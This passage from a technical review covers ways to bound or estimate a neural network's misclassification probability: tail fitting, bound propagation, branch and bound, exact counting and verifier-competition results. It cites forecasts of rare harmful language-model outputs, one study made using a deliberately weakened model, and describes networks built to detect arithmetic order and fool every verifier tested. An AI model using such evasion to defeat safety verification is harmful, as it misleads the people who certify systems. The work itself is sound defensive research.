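The published test closest to a cell with bounded inputs comes from finance. In *Accuracy estimation of neural networks by extreme value theory*, Junike and Oesting (2025) studied a network that predicts the price of an option from five inputs, each within a fixed range. They fitted a generalized Pareto tail to the pricing error. Since a continuous error on a bounded region has a maximum, the tail's shape parameter cannot be positive, but standard estimators often return a positive value. They first estimated the endpoint from the largest observed errors and then computed the shape parameter from it, which guarantees a negative value.

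Junike and Oesting applied the method to 100 test sets of 100,000 inputs each, and used all 10 million inputs together as the reference. The estimates were accurate for error sizes with probabilities between 0.25% and 0.01%. For rarer errors they were unreliable, which Junike and Oesting attribute to the uncertain endpoint. A probability of 0.01% corresponds to about ten inputs in a test set of 100,000, so the method smoothed the observed tail but did not reliably extend it to errors too rare to estimate well by simple counting. Markov's inequality, which bounds the tail using only averages, gave values that were far too high.

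Engineers have proposed similar fits for automated driving, where collisions are rare but near misses are not. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) reports that earlier studies fitted extreme-value distributions to measures of how critical a traffic situation was, to predict how often collisions happen.

The largest tests concern language models. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) gave each prompt a continuous score, which serves as the margin, based on the probability that the model responds with an unwanted behaviour. They assumed a Gumbel-type tail, in which the logarithm of the share of prompts above a score falls linearly with the score, then fitted a line to the ten highest scores and extended it. They used 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts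 asking for dangerous chemical or biological information. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. A forecast from a normal curve fitted to all the scores was too low 72% of the time. Accuracy within a factor of ten is useful for deciding whether to investigate further, but it is a wide error for a λ_i that has to meet a numerical limit.

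In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) improved the input to such forecasts by using importance sampling to estimate each prompt's probability of a harmful response. They drew responses from a version of the model that they had altered to be less safe. They report that extreme-value fits to these estimates accurately predicted average and worst-case harm on unseen prompts.

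An exponential tail is the wrong shape for a tail with an endpoint, but it usually overestimates the error probability, which is the safer mistake. In the example cell with c = 0.1998, an exponential tail with the correct average exceedance gives a λ_i of about 0.0005, which is 500 times too high. It is also higher than the upper bound of 0.0003 from 10,000 error-free draws, which requires no assumption about the tail.

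*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) splits the error of the straight-line forecast into random noise, an effect of curvature in the tail, and an effect of rare kinds of input missing from the sample. The last effect is unsafe because it makes the forecast too low. The paper also tests the method on real user prompts marked as toxic, scoring each by the probability that the response begins with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven language models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one example, with 250 prompts in the sample and 2,050 held back, it was too low by a factor of about 60.

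Schwarzer and Niekum argue that a better curve cannot solve this if scores on common inputs carry little information about scores on rare ones. They instead retrained the models to make the forecast more accurate, which reduced its squared error by factors of 14 to 60 in their two main experiments. If an assessor cannot change the classifier, the practical remedy is to sample the rare inputs separately, which requires already knowing what they are.

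## Verifiers that bound the probability itself

Several methods use a verifier's bounds to enclose the misclassification probability λ_i in a range, such as 0.05 to 0.08. The range is certain to contain λ_i if every step of the calculation is proved. Sampling and tail fitting estimate λ_i without proving anything about it. An ordinary verifier produces proofs, but it gives almost no information about λ_i once it has found an error.

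### From lines around the margin to a probability

CROWN computes a linear function of the inputs that never exceeds the margin. A verifier uses only the lowest value of this line in the cell, but Weng, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *PROVEN*, used the whole line. Wherever the line is positive, the margin is too, so the network is right on at least that share of the cell. A second line, which the margin never exceeds, gives the opposite limit. If g_L is the lower line and g_U the upper one, then

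P(g_U < 0) ≤ λ_i ≤ P(g_L ≤ 0).

A variant of the example network adds the second ReLU term instead of subtracting it, so the margin is c − (x1 − x2). With c = 0.15, the network errs in only one of the two triangles, and λ_i is 3.1%. If CROWN uses slope 0 for the second term, its lower line is 0.05 − (x1 − x2)/2, which has a minimum of −0.05 over the cell. A verifier that stops there reports the cell as unresolved. But the line is positive wherever x1 − x2 is below 0.1, which is 87.5% of the cell, so λ_i is at most 12.5%.

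PROVEN fails on the original network. The x1 and x2 terms cancel there, so the lower line is c − 0.2 everywhere. This is negative for both c = 0.15 and c = 0.1998, so the upper limit on λ_i is 1.

With hundreds of independent inputs, the exact distribution of a line is hard to compute, so PROVEN uses Hoeffding's inequality. Let μ be the lower line's value at the centre of the box, ε the half-width of the box, and ‖a‖ the square root of the sum of the squared coefficients. If μ is positive and each input is distributed symmetrically around the centre,

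λ_i ≤ exp(−μ²/(2ε²‖a‖²)).

This can be much better than a proof for every input, because random changes to many pixels partly cancel. Suppose all 784 pixels of an MNIST image have equal influence on the line. A proof for every input must allow for all 784 moving in the harmful direction at once. With an error probability of one in 10,000, it is enough to allow for the equivalent of 120 pixels, and with one in a million, 147. The measured gains are smaller, because the lines become looser as the box widens. The table shows half-widths averaged over ten images per network.

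| Network | Proved for every input | Proved for 99.99% of inputs | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 2 layers of 20 neurons | 0.0275 | 0.0491 | 79% |
| MNIST, 3 layers of 1,024 | 0.0240 | 0.0352 | 47% |
| CIFAR-10, 5 layers of 2,048 | 0.0023 | 0.0026 | 16% |
| CIFAR-10, 7 layers of 1,024 | 0.0019 | 0.0021 | 11% |

PROVEN adds almost nothing to CROWN's running time, and the time does not grow as the required error probability falls. However, it works poorly on wide boxes. Dong and colleagues' image cells are far wider than any box in the table, so PROVEN's upper limit on their misclassification probability would probably be 1.

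For independent inputs that stay inside the box, the guarantee is certain. The 99.99% that Weng and colleagues call a "confidence" is a share of inputs, not the confidence level of a sample. It applies to only one rival class, so an assessor has to add the limits for all the wrong classes to bound λ_i.

Their version for normally distributed noise is only an approximation, because the lines are valid only inside the box and the noise can fall outside it. They allow each pixel a standard deviation of up to a third of the half-width, which keeps a single pixel inside the box 99.7% of the time. At that setting, all 784 independent pixels are inside only about 12% of the time.

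### Cutting the cell into boxes

A single pair of lines often gives bounds that are too loose, and splitting the cell into smaller boxes tightens them. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (Boetius, Leue and Sutter, 2024) does this by adapting the branch and bound method used in ordinary verifiers.

1. Start with the whole cell as one undecided box and a range for λ_i from 0 to 1.
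2. Take the undecided boxes with the highest probability and compute bounds on the margin in each.
3. If the margin cannot be negative anywhere in a box, subtract the box's probability from the upper limit. If the margin is negative throughout, add the box's probability to the lower limit.
4. Halve the remaining boxes along one input and return to step 2.

Boetius and colleagues prove that the range is valid whenever the assessor stops, and that it shrinks to a single value if a margin of exactly zero has probability zero. They assume exact arithmetic and leave rounding errors to future work. The method accepts any distribution with a formula for the probability of a box, so inputs within the cell need not be uniformly distributed.

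The table shows the method applied to the example cell, with CROWN used for the bounds. Each round cuts every undecided square into quarters. A tie at a single point counts as decided because a point has no area.

| Squares per side | Range for λ_i, c = 0.15 | Range for λ_i, c = 0.1998 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |
| 2 | 0 to 0.5 | 0 to 0.5 |
| 8 | 0.031 to 0.094 | 0 to 0.031 |
| 64 | 0.059 to 0.066 | 0 to 0.0005 |
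| 512 | 0.0620 to 0.0630 | 0 to 0.0000076 |
| 2,048 | 0.0624 to 0.0626 | 0.0000005 to 0.0000029 |

With c = 0.1998, only the two corner squares stay undecided for most of the process, so bounding 69 squares is enough to reach the limit of 0.0000076. Simple Monte Carlo would need about 390,000 error-free draws to reach the same limit, and only at 95% confidence. If the cell's weight is 0.01, its largest possible contribution to λ is now less than one in ten million, compared with the cautious value of 0.01 after the verdict "violated".

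With c = 0.15, the border between right and wrong answers is longer. At 512 squares per side, 256 squares along the border are still undecided, and the method has computed bounds for about 1,000 squares. In a cell with d inputs, halving the width of the boxes multiplies the number along the border by about 2^(d−1). The factor is 2 with two inputs, 16 with five, and far too large for the method to be practical with 784.

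Zhao and colleagues' unit square also has only two inputs, so such a verifier would give each cell along the border between classes a narrow range for λ_i instead of only the verdict "violated".

Bounding the probability is already slow for networks with five inputs. Boetius and colleagues tested their method on three such networks from ACAS Xu, using encounters with a distant and much slower aircraft, where the score for "clear of conflict" should never be the highest. They ran the method on a desktop computer without a graphics card.

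| Network | Range after 10 seconds | Range after 1 hour | Exact error probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| N4,3 | 0.17% to 2.92% | 1.12% to 1.75% | 1.43% |
| N4,9 | 0% to 3.31% | 0.08% to 0.29% | 0.15% |
| N5,8 | 0.90% to 4.13% | 1.97% to 2.57% | 2.20% |

The exact values come from another program, which took between 4.5 and 12.5 hours on more powerful hardware. For N4,9, about 5,000 random draws would give a 95% interval as narrow as the verifier's range after an hour, and would take a fraction of a second on a network this small. Unlike the sampling interval, the verifier's range is certain to contain the true probability.

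Small cells are easier to handle than the large part of the input space that this test covers. In another test, Boetius and colleagues varied two of the five inputs by up to 5% of their range around 25 reference points. Bounding the probability of one output class took 21 seconds on average, compared with a published average of 33 minutes for an earlier program.

They also predicted income from census data, where the running time depended far more on the number of inputs than on the size of the network. It barely changed between 10 and 10,000 neurons, but with eight input variables the method exceeded its one-hour limit. They caution that the larger networks were no more accurate, so their class borders may have been as simple as those of the smaller ones.

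Better cuts help somewhat. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation*, draw random samples to find roughly where the border runs. They then fit a regression tree, which splits the inputs at the thresholds that best separate the sampled values, and use its splits as cuts. The samples only determine where to cut, and CROWN proves the result for each box, so the range is still guaranteed.

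On nine ACAS Xu networks with normally distributed inputs, between 1.5% and 7.6% of the probability was still undecided when the program stopped, after 47 to 386 seconds. Plain halving did not meet the same stopping rule within two hours. On a rocket-landing controller with nine inputs, the undecided share was between 8% and 65%. The whole undecided share counts towards the upper limit on λ_i, so none of these results can establish a limit as low as 1%.

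### Splitting on neurons

When a network has many inputs, ordinary verifiers split on neurons instead of cutting the cell. Boetius and colleagues considered this promising for probabilities too, but the resulting pieces are not boxes, and their probabilities take a lot of computation. Wang and Tsiotras (2025) based *BaB-prob* on neuron splitting.

In the example cell, one split on the sign of x1 − x2 makes the margin linear in both pieces, and the errors in each piece form one of the two triangles. With c = 0.15, the triangles fill 0.0025 of the cell's area of 0.04, so λ_i is exactly 0.0625. With c = 0.1998, λ_i is exactly one in a million. Cutting the cell into squares never gives an exact answer because the border is diagonal.

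*Closing the Loop* (2026) points out that basic bound propagation treats each neuron independently, so a condition on one neuron does not tighten the bounds on another. A program that uses this method therefore also has to split on x2 − x1, which adds two cases with no area.

For larger networks, BaB-prob keeps a list of branches, each defined by the signs of some neurons. In each branch, it uses linear bounds to approximate the event "these neurons have these signs and the margin is positive" with two sets of linear inequalities in the inputs. One set gives a lower limit on the event's probability and the other gives an upper limit. Adding up the lower limits and the upper limits over all branches gives lower and upper bounds on the probability of a correct answer. BaB-prob then splits the branch with the widest gap between its limits and repeats.

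A ReLU network has finitely many neurons, so the process must end. Wang and Tsiotras prove that the method is sound and complete if the branch probabilities are exact.

They used 30 correctly classified training images for each MNIST and CIFAR-10 network. To each image they added normally distributed noise, scaled so that 99.7% of it fell within a radius of 0.02 for MNIST or 0.01 for CIFAR-10. They picked one wrong class at random and asked whether the correct class outscored it with probability at least 0.95. Each method had 120 seconds per image on a fast graphics card. They also ran problems from the 2025 verifier competition, with noise matched to the size of each problem's original input box. The table gives the share of cases each method settled, using the better of BaB-prob's two rules for choosing neurons.

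| Problem | Inputs | PROVEN | Cutting boxes | BaB-prob |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 6 layers of 256 neurons | 784 | 23% | 23% | 100% |
| MNIST, 10 layers of 1,024 | 784 | 7% | 7% | 57% |
| CIFAR-10, largest convolutional network | 3,072 | 3% | 0% | 33% |
| Sentence classification | 30 | 35% | 42% | 99.8% |
| ACAS Xu | 5 | 10% | 92% | 48% |

The column for cutting boxes refers to the method of Boetius and colleagues. It does better than BaB-prob on ACAS Xu, where there are only five inputs to cut but 300 neurons to split. With 30 or more inputs, BaB-prob is clearly better. On the six-layer MNIST network, BaB-prob took 6 seconds per image on average, while PROVEN took 0.02 seconds but settled fewer than a quarter of the cases.

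These results are far too weak to support a reliability claim. A "yes" at a threshold of 0.95 means only that λ_i is at most 5% for one of the nine wrong classes. Even if all nine classes passed the same test, their limits would add up to 45%.

The experimental results also lack the certainty of the theory. Computing the branch probabilities exactly was too slow with this many inputs, so Wang and Tsiotras estimated each one from 100,000 Monte Carlo samples. Using a formula for the sampling error, they report a confidence above 1 − 10⁻⁴ in more than 99.5% of the settled cases. The formula requires the true variances, but they use estimates. This makes little difference at a threshold of 0.95, but for rare errors it brings back the problem that a sample without errors has an estimated variance of zero.

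The natural comparison for a statistical guarantee is simple Monte Carlo on the network itself, which the paper uses only as a reference on small test networks. If the network makes no errors in 180 forward passes, this shows that λ_i is at most 5% with the same confidence, and it covers all the wrong classes at once. More passes are necessary when λ_i is close to 5%. Sampling the network directly therefore seems the better choice for the question in these experiments.

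Neuron splitting would have an advantage if someone could compute or tightly bound the branch probabilities without sampling, as with the two triangles. Otherwise, a stricter threshold requires more samples. At this confidence, even 100,000 samples without an error can only show that a probability is below about 0.00009.

### Exact counting and its difficulty

In *The #DNN-Verification Problem*, Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2023) sought to compute the exact share of inputs that violate a property. Their algorithm, Exact Count, uses an ordinary verifier to check whether a box contains inputs that violate the property and whether it contains inputs that satisfy it, and halves the box if it contains both. Levy and colleagues used Exact Count to check RoMA.

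The count is guaranteed to be correct if the verifier is sound and complete. It is also finite, because Marzari and colleagues treat the inputs as a grid of numbers with limited precision. In their small example, 8,951 of 10,201 grid points (87.7%) violate the property.

The algorithm took three to four hours on networks with two inputs and two layers of 32 neurons. With five inputs, it did not finish in 24 hours. Marzari and colleagues prove that counting violating inputs is #P-complete. Problems in #P involve counting the solutions of a puzzle, while NP problems involve only deciding whether one exists. Their proof uses a known translation of 3-SAT puzzles into networks, in which each solution corresponds to exactly one violating input. A fast algorithm for counting violating inputs would therefore also count the solutions of any 3-SAT puzzle, and computer scientists do not expect such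 an algorithm to exist.

Approximating the count does not remove the difficulty. An algorithm that always came within a factor of two of the true number of errors could tell zero errors from one, and so decide whether any error exists. Sampling avoids this barrier because it guarantees only that its error is small relative to the whole cell, not relative to λ_i, and even that guarantee can fail with a small probability.

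For larger problems, Marzari and colleagues propose a randomised method, CountingProVe. It repeatedly cuts the box so that about half of the sampled errors lie on each side, then keeps one side at random. Once the remaining piece is small enough, it counts the errors there exactly and scales the result up to the whole box. Each run's estimate is deliberately a little too low on average, and the smallest of 350 estimates is a lower limit on the errors with at least 99% confidence. Counting correct answers in the same way gives an upper limit on the errors.

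CountingProVe's guarantee is statistical, and computing it is slow. For a two-input network with an exact error share of 20.78%, it returned an interval of 19.7% to 22.6% after 42 minutes. About 5,000 random draws would give an equally narrow interval at 99% confidence. On each of five ACAS Xu networks, CountingProVe took about four hours to produce an interval between 2.4 and 4.6 percentage points wide. Marzari and colleagues compare it only with exact counting, which makes it look faster than it would next to random sampling.

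### Finding where the errors are

A count does not show which inputs are safe. *Enumerating Safe Regions in Deep Neural Networks with Provable Probabilistic Guarantees* (Marzari, Corsi and colleagues, 2023) lists safe boxes with the method ε-ProVe, which draws n random inputs from a box and records the lowest and highest margins. If the lowest is not negative, ε-ProVe lists the box as safe. If the highest is negative, it marks the box as unsafe. Otherwise it cuts the box and repeats the test on each part.

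This method uses no verifier, so a "safe" box may contain errors. The guarantee comes from a 1942 result by Wilks. With probability 1 − Rⁿ, at least a share R of the box has margins no lower than the lowest in a sample of n points. This is equivalent to the exact binomial bound for an error-free sample. An assessor should therefore enter 1 − R, not zero, for a safe box, and needs a higher confidence for each box if the claim is to hold for all boxes together.

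ε-ProVe bounds λ_i poorly. On the ACAS Xu network N4,3, Boetius and colleagues used it to obtain an upper bound of 3.61% in 65 seconds, with 99.9% confidence. Their own method had a guaranteed upper bound of 2.92% after 10 seconds. In 13 of 36 cases, their method gave a tighter bound in less time. ε-ProVe's list of boxes is more useful for deciding where to retrain a network or where a system should not rely on it.

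*PREMAP* (Zhang, Wang and Kwiatkowska, 2024) also describes regions, but with proofs. The *preimage* of an output is the set of all inputs that produce it, so the preimage of a wrong answer in the example cell is the pair of triangles. PREMAP uses linear bounds to construct one region inside the preimage and another that contains it. It refines both by splitting on inputs and neurons, and the user can stop at any time. The share of the cell in the inner region is a lower limit on λ_i, and the share in the outer region is an upper limit.

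These limits are certain if the volumes of the regions are exact. In two dimensions, computing them means adding up areas. With hundreds of inputs, finding the volume of a many-sided region takes a great deal of computation, which also led Wang and Tsiotras to sample their branch probabilities.

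## How verdicts and estimates turn out to be wrong

The proofs described so far assume exact arithmetic and bug-free code, and the confidence bounds assume independent draws from the right distribution. These assumptions sometimes fail, and the best evidence on how often comes from VNN-COMP, a verifier competition that runs proof-based tools and a sampling-based tool on the same problems and penalises wrong answers.

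### The 2025 competition

In 2025, seven tools competed on about 2,700 problems in 16 main sets. Each problem had a time limit, and the tools ran on rented machines of equal cost.

In the contest, a proof or a valid counterexample earns 10 points, no answer earns nothing, and a wrong answer loses 150. A tool therefore gains points on average by answering "verified" whenever that answer has more than a 93.75% chance of being right. This scoring may suit a contest, but a verdict that is wrong one time in 20 is a poor basis for a claim of one error in a million.

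For most problems, nobody knows the right answer in advance. The organisers count a "verified" answer as wrong only if another tool produces a valid counterexample, so a false proof that nobody refutes earns full points.

In 2025 the organisers also had trouble deciding which counterexamples were valid. Kaulen and colleagues report that the same input sometimes gave different outputs on different hardware, so an error found on one machine could disappear on another. The organisers therefore published two sets of results. The first uses a strict rule, under which the input must violate the property when the organisers run it themselves, and the second allows a tolerance of 10⁻⁶.

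| Tool | Solved, strict rule | Incorrect, strict rule | Solved, with tolerance | Incorrect, with tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2,575 | 0 | 2,575 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 2,437 | 5 | 2,425 | 17 |
| PyRAT | 2,092 | 0 | 2,090 | 2 |
| CORA (Technical University of Munich) | 1,872 | 2 | 1,854 | 20 |
| nnenum (Stony Brook University) | 1,596 | 0 | 1,596 | 0 |
| SobolBox | 1,439 | 55 | 1,057 | 437 |
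| NNV | 1,101 | 0 | 1,082 | 19 |

The incorrect results include missing or invalid counterexamples as well as false proofs.

With the tolerance, 29% of the answers from SobolBox, the sampling-based tool, were wrong. Its incorrect results rose from 55 to 437, and the whole increase came from the sentence-classification problems, where they rose from 21 to 403. At least 647 of those 1,080 boxes contained an error, and SobolBox found an error in 215 of them.

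SobolBox treats the range of outputs that it finds by sampling and local search as the full range. The true minimum margin cannot be higher than the lowest one found, so any mistake makes the cell look safer than it is. In the example cell with c = 0.1998, the lowest margin among 10,000 random points is typically about 0.002, which looks safe. A local search from that point would reach the corner and find the misclassification. Local search fails in cells where the downhill path from every sampled point leads away from the misclassified inputs.

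### Which count to believe

The strict rule made the tools look more reliable because fewer counterexamples counted as refuting a proof. Tools that supplied borderline counterexamples still kept their points. On the 200 CIFAR-100 problems, NNV received credit for 190 "verified" answers and α,β-CROWN for 29 counterexamples, so at least 19 problems had two contradictory answers that both counted as correct. NNV ranked first on this set under the strict rule and last with the tolerance.

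The higher counts are probably closer to the truth. On the sentence problems, α,β-CROWN settled every box, with 433 proofs and 647 counterexamples, and no other formal tool proved more than 425. SobolBox received credit for 795 "verified" answers on the same problems under the strict rule. If the additional boxes had contained no errors, the complete verifiers should have proved many of them.

NNV's probabilistic mode uses a conformal method. It computes a range from a sample, and a new random output has at most a chosen probability of falling outside that range, so the method cannot rule out a rare counterexample. Kaulen and colleagues do not say which method produced NNV's CIFAR-100 answers. A probabilistic method would explain how NNV "verified" 190 problems when the winner proved 100.

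One set, SoundnessBench, does have known answers. The α,β-CROWN team built its 50 problems around planted counterexamples that standard attacks have difficulty finding, so every "verified" answer is false. CORA gave 18 such answers and NeuralSAT gave 12, and both earned points for them under the strict rule. α,β-CROWN found a counterexample in all 50 problems, but this is weaker evidence because its own team built the test.

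### What changed in 2026

Ladner and colleagues presented the next results on 24 July 2026, with 13 tools and 3,373 problems in the main sets. They had changed the rule for counterexamples so that the input must now lie exactly within the specified region, and the organisers run it in one fixed software environment. A counterexample can refute another tool's proof if its output violates the property exactly. If the output violates the property only within a tolerance of 10⁻⁴, the tool that submitted it still gets full points, but the counterexample cannot refute other tools' proofs.

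The change was made because a tolerance can produce a false counterexample. In the example cell with c = 0.2000005, the lowest margin is 0.0000005, so the network is right everywhere in the cell, but the 2025 tolerance would still accept the corner as a counterexample.

| Tool | Solved in 2026 | Incorrect in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 3,164 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 3,108 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 2,679 | 0 |
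| NeuralSAT | 2,637 | 94 |
| NNV | 1,991 | 0 |
| CORA | 1,776 | 1 |
| nnenum | 1,378 | 58 |
| SobolBox | 559 | 2 |
| Agate | 254 | 955 |

SobolBox became more accurate largely because it answered "verified" less often. Those answers fell from 1,122 under the strict rule of 2025 to 204, and on the sentence problems from 795 to none. On the sentence problems, 662 boxes are known to contain an error, and SobolBox, which treats the network as a black box, still found only 203 of them. SuperSimple, the deliberately basic tool, found all 662 with a gradient attack, so the errors were easy to reach by following the gradient. Neither year's competition measured how common errors were within a box, so some of SobolBox's wrong verdicts may have concerned boxes with a very small λ_i.

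Most of the large error counts in 2026 probably come from faulty counterexamples. Agate's developer traced its poor result partly to a late bug in the code that writes out counterexamples, and has since fixed it. Of NeuralSAT's 94 incorrect results, 86 were on the sentence problems, where it had none the year before. Adding those 86 to its 573 accepted counterexamples on that set gives 659, close to the 662 boxes with known errors. NeuralSAT may well have found real errors but returned inputs that failed the tighter check. The same could explain 54 of nnenum's 58 incorrect results. An assessor can catch faulty counterexamples by running one forward pass on each.

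A false proof is much harder to catch. ACT, a tool from the University of New South Wales that finished tenth, reported "verified" for all 200 problems on vision transformers. The winner verified 123, and ACT was far behind it on most other image problems. ACT received no penalty, but the set's designers had removed most problems in which an attack found an error, and they warn that the set may therefore fail to expose unsound verifiers. The score doesn't show whether ACT handles transformers unusually well or has a fault that no counterexample has revealed.

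Brix, Bak and colleagues (2024), in *The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)*, report that the α,β-CROWN team found unsound results from the verifier Marabou on this set. Marabou passed the problem to Gurobi, a commercial optimisation program, which could rule out a counterexample in cases where one was expected.

### Why a sound algorithm can give a false proof

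Computers round the result of each addition or multiplication, to about seven significant digits in 32-bit arithmetic. For the example cell with c = 0.20000001, the lowest margin in exact arithmetic is 0.00000001, so "verified" is correct. A 32-bit program stores 0.6 as about 0.600000024, 0.4 as 0.400000006 and c as 0.200000003. At the corner it computes a margin of about −0.000000015 and misclassifies the input. A 64-bit program classifies it correctly. Part of the discrepancy arises because the stored value of 0.6 lies slightly outside the cell, which makes borderline counterexamples like this one hard to judge.

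For an ordinary network, rounding matters only where the margin is very close to zero. When c = 0.2, inputs with a margin below 10⁻⁶ fill one forty-billionth of the example cell. Rounding can therefore make a proof strictly false while changing λ_i by a negligible amount.

Someone can design a network so that rounding determines the class it outputs. In 32-bit arithmetic, adding 0.5 to 100 million gives 100 million, so subtracting 100 million then leaves 0. If the program subtracts 100 million before adding 0.5, the result is 0.5. The designer can multiply this difference until it is large enough to change the class. A verifier that does the operations in one order may then prove a property that fails on a device that does them in the other.

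Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, built networks that detect the order and precision of the arithmetic and change their behaviour in response. They used these networks to mislead every verifier they tested. They distinguish theoretical soundness, where the bounds enclose the exact output, from practical soundness, where the bounds enclose what the deployed program computes. They prove that interval analysis and its variants can be theoretically sound without being practically sound, and they argue that practical soundness takes considerably more computation.

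This attack requires control over the network's weights, so it is a serious concern for a classifier bought from an outside supplier but much less so for one that the assessor's own organisation trained. Sampling on the deployed device avoids the gap because it measures the device's own outputs, but sampling on a development server has the same weakness as the proof.

The deployed network can also differ from the verified one because engineers often convert weights to 8-bit numbers or let a compiler merge layers. The 8-bit conversion can change the outputs far more than 32-bit rounding does. A proof about the verified network does not apply to the deployed one unless someone also bounds the difference between their outputs.

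Verifiers also have bugs. Edoardo Manino designed his 3-SAT problems partly to find them, because the right answer to each problem is known. Of the 100 problems in 2026, CORA got one wrong and SuperSimple got 14 wrong. A verifier can also misread a problem file and produce a valid proof of the wrong property. Until 2026 the competition's format for properties had no precise syntax, so each team wrote its own parser, and these parsers differed in what they accepted. The new version has a formal grammar and shared parsers.

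An assessor can test for some bugs with little computation by running the network on random inputs and checking that every neuron's value falls within the interval the verifier computed for it. A value clearly outside its interval reveals a bug, but a clean test does not show that the verifier is correct. The ACT tool includes a check of this kind.

### Rounding-aware bounds and proof checking

A verifier can allow for its own rounding by rounding every lower limit down and every upper limit up, which makes the intervals slightly wider but keeps the exact result inside them. PyRAT's developers say it is sound under floating-point arithmetic, and in 2026 they specified that this applies when it runs on an ordinary processor. PyRAT also uses graphics processors for larger networks, so an assessor may have to choose between speed and the stronger guarantee. Even that guarantee covers only the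 exact output, so the objection of Szász and colleagues still applies.

Another remedy is for the verifier to write down its proof for a separate program to check. For the example cell with c = 0.3, the proof would list two cases, x1 ≥ x2 and x1 ≤ x2, with the linear bound that holds in each. The checker would use exact fractions to confirm that the cases cover the cell and that the margin is at least 0.1 in both. The assessor then has to trust only the much simpler checker and the files that describe the network and the property, not the search, the optimisation program or the graphics processor.

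The drawback is that the proof grows with the search, since a branch-and-bound run that closes a million cases has to record and justify each one. VNN-COMP does not yet require such proofs, although the organisers named them as a longer-term goal in both years, so its results do not measure the overhead they would add.

Solvers for logic problems such as 3-SAT give some idea of how proof checking affects performance. The Karlsruhe Institute of Technology (KIT, 2026) entered a version of its parallel solver Mallob that checks proofs as it runs. That version performed "significantly weaker overall" but gave very high confidence in its results. It also used a different underlying solver, so proof checking may not account for the whole drop in performance.

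A third approach is to prove the verifier itself correct. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) cites a formally verified robustness certifier. It also cites a method that is sound under floating-point arithmetic and uses mixed-integer programming, which is optimisation in which some variables must be whole numbers.

### How estimates go wrong

Sampling needs little code, so there are fewer places for bugs. Its failures come mostly from where the samples fall.

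The simplest case is an error region so small that the samples miss it. The exact binomial bound allows for this, so the result is wrong only if someone reports zero instead of the bound, as SobolBox in effect did for hundreds of boxes in 2025. SobolBox could not simply have reported the binomial bound, because that bound requires independent random samples and SobolBox spreads its points evenly through the box.

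Multilevel splitting can miss a separate region of errors, and CLEVER can fail on a network with masked gradients. In both cases, the spread between runs measures only random variation, so close agreement between runs is weak evidence that the estimate is right.

A wrong assumption about how inputs are distributed within a cell is harder to notice, because the sample contains no sign of it. Suppose that in the cell with c = 0.1998 a camera fault pushes all real inputs into a square of side 0.002 in the corner where x1 = 0.6 and x2 = 0.4. The error triangle fills 0.5% of that square, so λ_i in use is 0.005. An assessor who draws 30,000 uniform inputs will probably find no errors and report a bound of 0.0001, which is 50 times too low. With 3 million draws, the assessor would typically find about three errors and report 0.0000026, about 2,000 times too low. The extra draws make the estimate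 more precise only for the uniform distribution, which the real inputs do not follow.

A correct proof that the cell contains no errors would still hold, because it covers every distribution of inputs inside the cell. If the fault pushed inputs out of the cell, neither the proof nor the sample would apply to them.

### Error rates stated in advance

An assessor chooses the failure rate of a confidence bound beforehand. If 5% is too high, the assessor can use a 99.9% bound, which requires about 2.3 times as many error-free inputs for the same limit. The assessor can't choose a verifier's failure rate, which is zero in theory but unknown in practice.

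| Result | Failure rate stated in advance | Why the real rate may be higher | What reduces the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact binomial bound | Yes, chosen by the assessor | Wrong distribution, dependent draws, extending the sample after seeing it | Inputs recorded in use, a sample size fixed in advance |
| Zero from multilevel splitting | No | The points never reached the errors | More moves, starting points found by attacks |
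| Probability from a fitted tail | Only if the curve is right | The tail changes shape beyond the data | A proved minimum margin, separate samples of rare inputs |
| "Verified" from sampling and local search | No | The search missed the errors | A gradient attack, a formal verifier |
| "Verified" from a sound verifier | Zero in theory | Rounding, bugs, a different deployed network | A checked proof, tests on the deployed device |

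Competition results give only a rough idea of a verifier's real failure rate. In 2025, α,β-CROWN produced 1,493 "verified" answers in the main sets, and no other tool refuted any of them. These problems are not a random sample of the cells that an assessor cares about, because the teams propose the problems and vote on which to include. A false proof also stays hidden if no tool finds the counterexample. Even if the sample were random and every false proof had come to light, the 95% upper bound on α,β-CROWN's rate of false proofs would be 0.2%, which is 2,000 times larger than one in a million.

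A second verifier helps most if it shares little code with the first. SuperSimple computes its bounds with a library written by the α,β-CROWN team, so a bug in that library could lead both tools to the same false proof. α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT, Bright and Vibecheck can all call Gurobi, the optimisation program involved in Marabou's unsound results.

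## What it costs to assess thousands of cells

At ten seconds per cell, assessing 170,000 cells takes about 20 days. Sampling time is proportional to the number of forward passes per cell times the number of cells, so it is easy to predict. Verification time is harder to predict because a minority of difficult cells can take longer than all the others combined.

### Passes per cell times cells

Zhao and colleagues published the average sampling time per cell for five sets of data, which gives these totals.

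| Data | Cells | Seconds per cell | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Siemens unit square | 62,500 | 0.04 | 42 minutes |
| Artificial points, sparse | 62,500 | 0.03 | 31 minutes |
| Artificial points, dense | 250,000 | 0.04 | 2.8 hours |
| MNIST | 170,000 | 0.43 | 20 hours |
| CIFAR-10 | 23,000 | 6.74 | 43 hours |

The image times are probably too low for a network that is good enough to use. Webb and colleagues needed a few minutes per MNIST image for multilevel splitting, several hundred times longer than 0.43 seconds. Zhao and colleagues' times were probably shorter because their networks made so many errors. The average λ_i was 0.107 for MNIST and 0.238 for CIFAR-10, and in a cell with that many errors, splitting reaches level zero at the first ranking, before it has to move any points. Rare errors would take several more levels. Zhao and colleagues also don't report the hardware or the number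 of samples per cell, so an assessor can't scale their times to another network.

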